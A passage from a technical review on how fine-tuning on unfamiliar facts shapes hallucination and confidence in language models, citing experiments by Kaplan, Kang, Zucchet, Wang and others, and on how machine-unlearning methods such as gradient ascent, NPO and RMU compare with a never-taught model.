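Training on obscure facts can do harm even if the model saw them in pretraining. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compared training on well-known facts with training on obscure ones. In a simulation where every fact had appeared in pretraining, accuracy on held-out questions was about 10% better after training on the well-known facts than after training on the obscure ones.

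A controlled test with Llama-2-7B used training questions whose answers were the USA, soccer or actor, split into two sets by how popular the subject was. For example, one set might include a question about a well-known actor's occupation, and the other a question about an obscure actor's. None of the test questions had any of these three answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The model scored only 20.1% without fine-tuning, so both training sets improved its accuracy, and the result does not show that obscure facts made it worse than it was at the start.

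Ghosal and colleagues think that training on obscure facts teaches a model to take a shortcut. When asked for someone's occupation, the model can either use what it has stored about that person or take the shortcut of naming a common occupation. If it has stored little about the person, fine-tuning strengthens the shortcut more than the recall of stored facts. Their explanation is based on attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. A model that takes the shortcut gives too little weight to the person's name and too much to the word "occupation".

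They prove that this can happen in a network with a single attention layer. They define the salience of a fact as

S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

where φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, and W is the matrix that stores associations between them. S is therefore the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer. Training on a low-salience fact tends to move attention from the subject to the question's wording. Because other questions of that type share the wording, attention shifts away from their subjects too. The network gives a wrong answer when attention to the subject falls to d/S or below, for some constant d. If d is 0.2, a fact with a salience of 1 fails at an attention of 0.2, but one with a salience of 4 survives until attention reaches 0.05.

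If this is right, poorly stored facts should suffer most. In the controlled test, the two training sets gave similar accuracy on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap grew as less popular questions were added. Llama's attention to the subject was also lower after training on obscure facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) intervened directly on attention in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B extra pretraining on biographies of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of these people and about others it had never encountered. When every fine-tuning question of one type, such as where someone studied, was about unknown people, the model's accuracy on that type fell by more than half for known people held out of the fine-tuning, and its attention to the names also fell.

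They then added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers, and accuracy recovered substantially on the affected type of question and on real facts from Wikidata. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that attention to names in particular was responsible, because on the Wikidata questions attention to the names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved.

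Dang and colleagues also found that the share of unknown facts matters less than how they are distributed. Accuracy declined gradually as the unknown share grew if known examples of the same type stayed in the training data. Without those known examples, even a few unknown ones did severe damage.

### Separating new facts from fine-tuning itself

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence to date in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. Test accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them.

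Held-out accuracy stayed stable and finished at 95.8% when the training data excluded the Unknown facts, so the decline depends on those facts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended at about 85% with the Unknown facts and 95% to 97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts in the smallest model. But training without new facts also did damage. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts dropped from around 15% to 4% or 5% when the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts, and stayed near 14% when the training included Unknown ones. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice with easy facts made harder facts even more difficult to retrieve.

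### Guessing, capacity and interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, including those it can't answer from memory, so it learns to guess. The second is that the model runs out of room, so new facts displace old ones. The third is interference, in which learning about one subject disturbs what the model has stored about similar subjects.

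To separate them, the researchers taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but accuracy on held-out facts fell by nearly 40 points with a million name-like places and by no more than 4 with a million random codes. Changing the countries to invented names or codes made little difference.

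They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place with pieces of random code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. Training on 10,000 places of each kind gave these results:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
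|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The experiment with a million codes is strong evidence against a simple lack of room, but weaker evidence against guessing. A model might learn to guess a country whenever it sees an unfamiliar place name, and that habit might not carry over from "Loc_fcfb46ee" to Milan because the two look so different. The graded results would also fit this account. The wrong answers could help distinguish guessing from interference. Interference should push the answer for Milan towards the countries taught for the most similar invented names, while guessing should produce countries that are common in general.

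Dang and colleagues found a similar effect with question wording. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task reduced accuracy on that task by 25.6%. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on a task with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on one with the same meaning but different wording. Shared wording could spread both a habit of guessing and interference between facts.

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a model of memory in which each subject has a vector, called its key, and each answer has a vector of its own. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score for Greece whenever the model sees a similar key. The change in the score of answer y for an old subject h is

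change = η⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_y is the vector for answer y, u_new is the vector for the new answer, and ū is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current predictions. The last term is the overlap between the new subject's key and the old one's. Suppose one update raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1. Greece's score for Milan then rises by 0.7 if Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, and by 0.1 if the overlap is 0.1. If Italy had led Greece by 0.5 for Milan and Italy's score stayed the same, the model would now answer Greece instead of Italy for Milan with the 0.7 overlap, but not with the 0.1 overlap.

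Over many new facts, the predicted chance of forgetting falls as this quantity rises:

m / (η√(S/d))

m is the right answer's original lead over its nearest rival, d is the number of dimensions, and S is now the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old one. This fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts, which presumably had smaller leads.

However, the formula doesn't work well for comparing training sets of different sizes. With a similarity of 0.45, a million codes give an S of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000. By this formula, the codes should have caused more forgetting, but they caused less. The measured similarities may be too high, perhaps because all the representations share a large component. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

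### Learning new facts with less damage

If the model doesn't need to learn the new facts, restricting which parameters can change prevents most of the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers and froze the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. When they froze the attention layers and updated the feed-forward layers instead, the model learned the new facts and forgot as much as under ordinary fine-tuning.

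This doesn't fit the simplest version of Ghosal and colleagues' explanation, in which changes to the attention parameters cause the harm. But attention also depends on the output of earlier layers, so it can shift even when its own parameters stay fixed.

To teach new facts with less forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a frozen copy, and then added the new facts while penalising the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities:

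total loss = training loss + λ × difference from the frozen copy

They set λ to 1. A higher value reduced forgetting further but slowed the learning of new facts. The table compares this method with others that restrict changes to the parameters.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
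| Penalty for moving away from earlier parameters | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Greater protection for parameters important to known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation also worked when the penalty covered only the frozen copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but not when it covered 76 random tokens. It therefore seems to protect the old facts by preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers.

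The evidence from more realistic training is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 facts it had known well. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%. The final score was 7.4 points below the peak, but the model answered only six fewer questions correctly than it had at the start. Final accuracy was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

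Mixing known facts into the training data has had uneven results. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts and measured the rate at which old facts moved to a worse knowledge category. With ten new facts, adding ten known facts for each new one reduced this rate from 0.245 to 0.158. With 50 new facts, the same mix raised it slightly, from 0.148 to 0.160. With 3,000, the model learned only 48% of the new facts when known facts were added, compared with 98% when it trained on the new facts alone.

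The order of the training examples may matter more. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and put known examples at the end. When the known examples made up 20% of the data, accuracy approached that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well.

### Lost facts and facts out of reach

Gekhman and colleagues define the hallucinations they study as wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly before training. For example, a model that used to place Milan in Italy might now place it in Greece. A model that never knew where Benedict is and makes up the answer "Louisiana" is also hallucinating, because it gives a false answer as if it knew it, but what it can answer hasn't changed. Gekhman and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned model, trained on half known and half Unknown facts, answered every test question,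 so its lost accuracy took the form of wrong answers and not refusals.

Gekhman and colleagues note that a model that answers wrongly may have erased the fact, or may still hold it but fail to produce it, and they count both as hallucinations. In Ghosal and colleagues' one-layer network, shifting attention can produce a wrong answer while the stored association stays intact. Kaplan and colleagues also suggest that some of the forgetting is degraded recall.

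The best evidence that training on unknown facts impairs recall, rather than erasing known facts, comes from Dang and colleagues, who trained models on unknown facts first and known facts last. Accuracy on known facts recovered, although the final examples contained none of the tested facts and so could not have taught the model those answers again. It recovered even for types of fact that the final examples left out. The answers must therefore have largely survived the training on unknown facts. But these models normally trained for only three epochs, and Dang and colleagues indicate that learning most of the new facts takes closer to 20, so longer training might erase more.

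### Confidence on the lost facts

None of these experiments measures how training changes a model's confidence about the facts it lost. They score only the answers, so they can't distinguish a model that says "Greece" with full confidence from one that gives the same answer but would admit to being unsure about Milan.

When a language model can no longer recall which country Milan is in, its confidence that it knows should fall if that confidence depends on recalling an answer, but stay high if it depends on familiarity, because Milan is still a famous city. Under the memory model of Kaplan and colleagues, the answer's probability might fall at first. When Greece's score catches up with Italy's, the two are equal, so neither can have a probability above one half. Further training could then make the language model certain of the wrong country.

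Pletenev and colleagues report that their model became more confident after fine-tuning and rarely refused to answer. They describe the model as a whole, so it could be more confident on average but less confident about the facts it had lost.

Fu and colleagues' results come closer. Their model must have lost the correct answers to at least 126 of the 1,000 held-out questions. When asked whether it knew the answer to each question, it output "yes" for nearly all 1,000, including most of those whose answers it had lost. But the probability it assigned to each "yes" might still have fallen.

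Kaplan and colleagues' setup would suit a paired comparison between the facts a model lost and those it kept, because the model knows all the held-out facts well at the start. The model trained without new facts would show how much fine-tuning alone shifts confidence.

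## How training on unfamiliar questions changes confidence in unknown answers

Training on unknown facts could also change how a model responds to questions whose answers it never knew. Kaplan and colleagues considered a learned habit of guessing as a possible reason models get known cities wrong, but the idea began as an explanation for why models make up answers to questions they can't answer.

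### The argument that fine-tuning teaches guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument in an April 2023 lecture. The Decoder reported that he described two types of hallucination, one of which was "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty. Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) credits Schulman and explains the reasoning in more detail.

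Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce written answers. If the training includes a question that the model can't answer, Goldberg argues, the model might memorise the answer, which is harmless but not very useful, or it might generalise and learn to make things up. Developers can't simply leave such questions out, because they don't know which facts the model has. Goldberg concludes that truthful answers require reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so they would score badly in the long run.

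*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a more general version of the argument. It discusses GPT-2 and GPT-3 as current models, so it probably predates the lecture. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate expert demonstrations. If the expert knows something that the model doesn't, the model has to imitate the expert's response without that information:

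P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is the response, h is the missing information, and the sum covers every possible h. Sampling a response from P(x) is the same as picking h at random, weighted by how likely the model considers each value, and then responding as if that value were known to be true. For example, a model asked "Where is Benedict located?" might give Louisiana a 30% chance. An expert who knew the location would state it without hedging, so a model that imitated experts perfectly would answer "Louisiana" without hedging 30% of the time. The probability of that answer would accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, even though the wording would not express any.

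One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base models and models with further reinforcement learning. Another replied that the result combined models of different sizes, and that supervised fine-tuning did better than the main reinforcement learning method only in the largest model. A third thought Goldberg's argument might not apply when fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, because the model could then learn the facts. The discussion did not settle the matter, because nobody in it had varied the number of unknown facts in the training data.

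*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, offers a related explanation. It argues that most evaluations penalise uncertain responses, so a model gets a better score by guessing. If this is right, reinforcement learning that scores responses the same way would also teach models to guess.

### Fallback answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran controlled tests on Llama-2-7B. They propose that if a model can't learn the answers to individual questions, it can still reduce its training loss by learning a "blind guess", the one response that works best on average across all the unfamiliar examples:

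blind guess = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward rule for example i, and L is the loss. P is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will default to P on new unfamiliar questions.

The first test used the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and two training sets. In one set, the correct letters were evenly spread over A to D. In the other, half of the unfamiliar examples had B as their target and half had C. If a model can't tell which of these examples have B and which have C, its average loss on them is ln 4, or 1.39, when it spreads its probability evenly over all four letters, but only ln 2, or 0.69, when it splits it evenly between B and C.

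Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C. The models' training differed only in the targets of the unfamiliar examples, so those targets must have caused the difference.

The first model trained on correct answers to unfamiliar questions, and its answer probabilities moved towards 25%, which is the right confidence for a model that has no idea which of four options is correct. The training taught it to choose a letter, as the task required, but not to give any one letter a high probability. This result does not fit the idea that this kind of training teaches *confident* guessing.

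Kang and colleagues then used TriviaQA, where the model could also respond "I don't know". They compared three ways of labelling the training questions.

| Training labels | Responses as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answer for every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same share of "I don't know", but unrelated to familiarity | No change with familiarity |

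The third model is a control. Its training data contained "I don't know" as often as the second model's, but it didn't learn when to use the phrase, so exposure to the phrase alone can't explain the second model's behaviour.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Every model received 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, points on average. One group of models also received −3 for declining, so guessing was always at least as good, and these models guessed more as questions became less familiar. The other group received 0 for declining, which made answering worthwhile only when p was above 0.6, and these models declined more often. The reward therefore determined whether models learned to guess or decline, and a model had already learned to decline through supervised fine-tuning alone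 on the relabelled TriviaQA data. Both results are evidence against Goldberg's claim that truthful answers require reinforcement learning.

Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make their models decline to answer 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% on TriviaQA. Goldberg had warned that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it.

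### Confidence in a proposed answer

The test closest to measuring confidence used reward models, which score another model's responses during reinforcement learning. The reward model saw a question and a proposed answer and predicted whether the answer was correct (1) or wrong (0). This prediction is much like P(True), but it comes from a specially trained model.

Kang and colleagues trained two versions of a model. In both, half of the proposed answers to familiar questions were correct. For unfamiliar questions, the proposed answers were all correct in the first version's training data and all wrong in the second's. As test questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions approached 1 (correct) and the second's approached 0 (wrong), whether or not the proposed answer was correct. Both versions' confidence in unfamiliar answers came from the labels in their training data,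 so a user could not use it to judge whether a particular answer was right.

Kang and colleagues also found this effect in longer writing. They trained models to write short biographies and plot summaries, scoring 2 points for each true statement and −3 for each false one, and compared two reward models trained to predict these scores. The reward model trained on responses by GPT-3.5, which could be correct about subjects that Llama-2-7B didn't know, greatly overestimated the rewards for unfamiliar subjects. The one trained on Llama-2-7B's own responses, which were mostly wrong about those subjects, did not.

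| Share of generated facts that were true | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama-2-7B's responses | 64% | 80% |

The models in the last row produced at least as many true facts as those with supervised fine-tuning, and far fewer false ones, so they did not raise their share of true facts simply by saying less. They became vaguer, however, about unfamiliar subjects. For a programme called "Sam and Friends", the supervised model invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy, while the other model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

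Kang and colleagues defined "unfamiliar" loosely. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of the pretrained model's 12 sampled answers were wrong, so the model could have been right up to 5 times. On MMLU, the cutoff corresponds to giving the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Many unfamiliar examples were therefore partly known, and the researchers acknowledge that their account doesn't describe such cases well. The models could also have learned to decline questions that look hard in general.

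### Relabelling unknown questions

*R-Tuning (2023)* had already based a training method on the learned-guessing explanation. Like Goldberg, it attributes hallucination to fine-tuning that forces a model to complete every answer. The method first checks which questions in the training data the model can answer, then keeps the answers to those and trains the model to express uncertainty or decline on the rest. The paper calls the resulting ability to decline a "meta-skill" and reports that it carries over to other tasks and improves with training on several tasks at once.

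That transfer is evidence that the model hasn't just memorised which topics to decline, which would be the narrowest kind of shortcut. The model may still be relying on a general sense of difficulty, since that could also transfer.

Later tests found a cost. The model that Gekhman and colleagues trained on relabelled questions also declined some that it could probably have answered.

Zhou and colleagues adapted the method for models that receive documents from a search system. A question that the model can't answer from memory may become easy with the right document, and "I don't know" would then be the wrong label. Their version puts documents in the training prompts and labels each question with an answer or a refusal, depending on whether the model can answer it using those documents. An "I don't know" label that was correct when the model was tested may also become wrong if later fine-tuning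 adds the missing fact to the model's parameters.

### Overconfidence about people a model has never seen

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and learned about 64,000 people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer, drawn at random from fixed lists, so one person's attributes could not help a model predict another's.

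The researchers wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising whole sentences. Because the name and the type of attribute always came before the value, the probability the model gave to the value measured how well it knew the fact.

To judge these probabilities, Zucchet and colleagues compared the model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline. This is the lowest average loss possible for a model that knows how common each value is but knows nothing about individual people. Suppose there are ten equally likely universities. A model that gives each a probability of 0.1 always has a loss of

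−ln(0.1) = 2.30 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. Now suppose the model picks one university arbitrarily, gives it a probability of 0.91 and gives each of the other nine 0.01. The pick is right one time in ten, so the average loss is

0.1 × (−ln 0.91) + 0.9 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 4.15 nats

Both models would name the right university 10% of the time, so they are equally accurate, but the second model's loss is nearly twice as high because it is confident without reason. In this example, a model with no knowledge gets the lowest average loss by giving every answer the same probability.

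Training went through three stages. The model quickly learned how common each value was, and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for some time, while the model could write plausible biographies but not recall anyone's details. Finally, the model began to learn facts about individual people, and its loss fell below the baseline.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Shortly after the second stage ended, its loss on these people rose above the baseline. As the model learned where the people in its training data had studied, it also became confident about where people outside that data had studied.

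The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about people it had learned about. Its highest probability was lower on average, and its probabilities were more spread out. Its answer probability therefore partly indicated whether it knew a person, and a suitable threshold could have caught some of the false answers. Its written answers didn't show this difference, because every training biography stated its facts outright and gave no example of declining to answer.

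The timing doesn't fit the simplest version of the learned-guessing explanation. Throughout the second stage, training rewarded the model for stating facts it didn't know, yet its probabilities stayed close to the baseline. It became overconfident when it started to learn the facts. This may have happened because the invented people shared parts of their names. The names came from lists of 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames, so each surname belonged to about 64 people in the training data. A new name might partly match several of them and lead the model to predict one of their universities. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the answers about unfamiliar people.

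These results also seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, but the number of training examples left unlearned can explain the difference. Their model predicted the average distribution for unfamiliar questions, a blind guess that a model learns to make when some training examples remain too hard to learn individually. In the biographies, the model eventually learned most of the people, so it had few unlearned examples from which to learn how to handle an unknown name.

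### Known data and overconfidence

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that training a model on data it already knows makes it overconfident, while training it on new knowledge improves its calibration. This appears to contradict the learned-guessing explanation.

The researchers sorted training questions into known and unknown using a variant of Gekhman and colleagues' sampling method. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using six training sets of equal size that ranged from entirely unknown to entirely known. They measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave any answer. Expected calibration error generally rose with the share of known data, both on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other tests. Replacing even a fifth of the unknown data with known data increased the error. The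 pattern also appeared in Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and with medical questions without answer options.

With known data, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps but confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown data the two rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on known data had an average confidence above 85% on its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown data.

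The usual loss function explains why confidence keeps rising. If a model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90, its loss is 0.105. Raising the probability to 0.99 reduces the loss to 0.010, although the answer stays the same. For nearly every known example, greater confidence in the answer the model already favours reduces the loss, whereas for unknown examples it at first increases the loss.

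Selecting the training questions may add to this effect. In the known set, the model's original answer is almost always right, so the model could learn that its first choice is reliable, which would be wrong for a test set that also contains questions it can't answer. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues changed the natural mix of questions by deleting a quarter of the known examples from the full training sets, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge, another science test, but got worse on OpenBookQA.

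Because deletion was unreliable, they developed a method called CogCalib, which keeps the known examples but discourages the model from becoming too sure of them. It treats an example as known if the loss on its correct answer is below a threshold, and updates the threshold as the model learns. The total loss is

total loss = ordinary loss + I × α × calibration penalty

The indicator I is 1 for known examples and 0 for unknown ones, and α sets the strength of the penalty. One possible penalty is label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct answer below 1. With four options and a smoothing factor of 0.1, for example, the target is 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B with label smoothing.

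| Dataset | Calibration error, ordinary fine-tuning | Calibration error, CogCalib | Accuracy, ordinary → CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2% | 2.5% | 84.8% → 85.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5% | 4.8% | 81.4% → 81.6% |
| Winogrande, small | 20.5% | 8.9% | 78.0% → 80.1% |
| Winogrande, medium | 14.8% | 4.1% | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| BoolQ | 9.5% | 2.0% | 90.1% → 90.2% |

Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, the calibration error on MMLU's psychology questions was 14.8% with CogCalib and 23.4% without it. Penalising unknown examples as well as known ones reduced accuracy, which supports treating the two groups differently.

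These results don't establish that CogCalib makes a model better at recognising what it doesn't know, because making an overconfident model less confident about everything would also reduce calibration error. AUROC would show whether the model's confidence better separates what it knows from what it doesn't, but Wang and colleagues compare the methods on accuracy and calibration error. The tasks also limit what "known" means. In Winogrande, the model has to identify the noun a pronoun refers to, so a known example is one it gets right rather than a fact it has stored.

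### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the test questions and the measures.

| | Training examples | Test questions | Measure of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Familiar and unfamiliar questions | New questions, grouped by familiarity | Answer probability, or whether the model declines |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Invented biographies | People absent from training | Probability of each attribute value |
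| Wang and colleagues | Known and unknown questions in varying shares | New questions, most of which the model can answer | Highest answer probability |

Good calibration over a whole test can hide overconfidence on unknown questions. For example, a model might get 76 of 80 familiar questions right and 4 of 20 unfamiliar ones. If it reports 80% confidence on every question, its calibration error is zero, because it is right 80% of the time overall. Yet it is 60 percentage points too confident on the unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues' calibration results could therefore be correct even if training on unknown data made a model too willing to answer questions it knew nothing about.

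The experiments also differ in what counts as "new knowledge". Learning to answer an unfamiliar science question may teach a model a principle or a way of reasoning that helps with other science questions, which would explain why accuracy on the test questions rose along with confidence. Learning where one invented person studied can't help a model answer the same question about someone else, so any added confidence about people it hasn't learned about is unjustified. Multiple-choice questions complicate the comparison because a model with no idea of the answer would sometimes pick the right option by chance. If a model never picked the right option in repeated attempts, it probably favoured a wrong one, and training on that question would correct a misconception instead of filling a gap.

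Longer training could reverse the effect of unknown data. An unknown example becomes a known one once the model has learned it, and CogCalib's changing threshold accounts for this. Further training on that example should then raise the model's confidence, as it does for any known example. Similarly, the model trained on biographies was sensibly uncertain before it learned the facts and overconfident about strangers afterwards. The benefit that Wang and colleagues found may therefore depend on stopping training before the model has fully learned the unknown examples.

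Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on known data was more prone to high confidence in wrong answers than one whose training included unknown facts, and it gave its wrong answers more than 85% confidence. If training on unknown facts were the main cause of this overconfidence, the model trained on known data should have been less prone to it. The learned-guessing explanation seems to account better for a model's willingness to answer, which Kang and colleagues changed by altering the labels on unfamiliar questions, than for the probability it puts on its answers.

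The same distinction may help explain the results when Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, most of which it could already answer. Repeated training on known facts could have made its answer probabilities less informative, and the lack of examples of declining to answer could have made it more likely to say yes when asked whether it knew. Researchers could separate these effects by training models on known facts, unknown facts or a mixture of both, with and without "I don't know" among the responses. Throughout training, they would measure answer probability and refusals on invented facts that none of the models had seen.

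## Whether unlearning makes a model resemble one that never knew

Unlearning lets researchers run the tests with taught facts in reverse, by removing a fact the model knows. If the model's confidence follows its knowledge, that confidence should then fall, even if the subject is still familiar.

The test works only if unlearning removes the fact from the model. Unlearning might stop a model from naming Marta Quill as the designer of the Port Ellery lighthouse but leave the fact in its parameters. If the model then reports that it doesn't know the designer, the report is accurate about the answer it will give but inaccurate about what it has stored. If it reports that it does know, researchers who check only its answers will record an illusion, although the report may correctly reflect a fact that the model can't produce. Researchers therefore need to determine what unlearning did to the knowledge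 before interpreting a change in confidence.

### The never-taught standard

Exact unlearning means training a model again without the forget set, which costs too much for large models. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark for removing news articles and the Harry Potter books, state the goal of cheaper methods as

m(unlearned model, D) ≈ m(never-taught model, D)

where m is any measure and D is any set of text or questions. Confidence is one such measure, so an unlearned model should be as confident as the never-taught model, which may not mean zero confidence.

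A never-taught model can still do fairly well on questions about the forget set. Lee and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answers. The model they trained on all their news articles scored 63.9 on these questions, and the never-taught model scored 33.1. Some answers are easy to guess, and a wrong answer can share words with the right one.

When retraining is too expensive, researchers can compare forgotten items with similar items the model has never seen. This works well for some image classifiers. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a classifier retrained without 10% or 50% of its images had the same distribution of confidence on the missing images as on new test images.

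The substitute can fail with facts, because a model may infer some of them. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) examined TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The model retrained without some of these authors had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the omitted answers and about 8 nats on new questions of a similar kind. The style of the remaining answers apparently made the omitted ones easier to predict.

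Repeated retraining also produces slightly different models. In the median model family that Yang and Yeung tested, the probability of the answer changed by a factor of more than 2.5 (0.93 nats) between retraining runs for one fact in ten. A difference of that size between an unlearned model and a never-taught one is therefore weak evidence that unlearning failed.

### How unlearning methods work

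Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss, −ln P(answer), on answers in the forget set. Reducing an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.01 raises the loss from 0.1 to 4.6, and reducing it to one in a million raises the loss to 13.8. Nothing in the objective stops training once the answer is as unlikely as it would be for a model that was never taught it.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, makes the training gentler as the answer becomes less likely. For one forget-set example, its loss is

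−(2/β) × ln σ(−β × ln(P/P₀))

Here P is the example's current probability, P₀ is its probability before unlearning, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1. Differentiating the loss with respect to ln P gives the strength of the downward push:

2σ(β × ln(P/P₀))

NPO's push starts at 1 and shrinks as P falls, whereas gradient ascent's push stays at 1. But with β at 0.1, NPO's push is still 0.54 after ln P has fallen by 10 nats, which makes the example about 22,000 times less likely. So NPO, like gradient ascent, doesn't stop when P reaches the level of a model that never learned the example.

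RMU, or representation misdirection, scrambles the model's internal activity. As Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describes it, RMU pushes the activity on forget-set text towards a random direction at one layer. In simplified form, the loss is

‖h(x) − c × u‖²

where h(x) is the activity, u is the random direction and c sets its length. The later layers then receive input from which they can't easily produce the answer.

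Developers can also fine-tune a model to refuse forget-set questions by answering "I don't know". The loss, −ln P("I don't know"), can fall while the model retains the fact, so a refusal is poor evidence that the fact was removed.

All these methods can damage the rest of the model. Researchers usually limit the damage by adding a second term:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities on that set. λ sets the weight of the retain loss. The table shows what happened when Lee and colleagues removed news articles from Llama-2-7B.

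| Model | Score on forget-set questions | Score on retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Never taught | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary retain loss | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO with penalty | 49.0 | 45.4 |

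Gradient ascent with the ordinary retain loss nearly matched the never-taught model on the forget set, but it halved the score on the retain set. A fall in confidence could therefore reflect general damage to the model.

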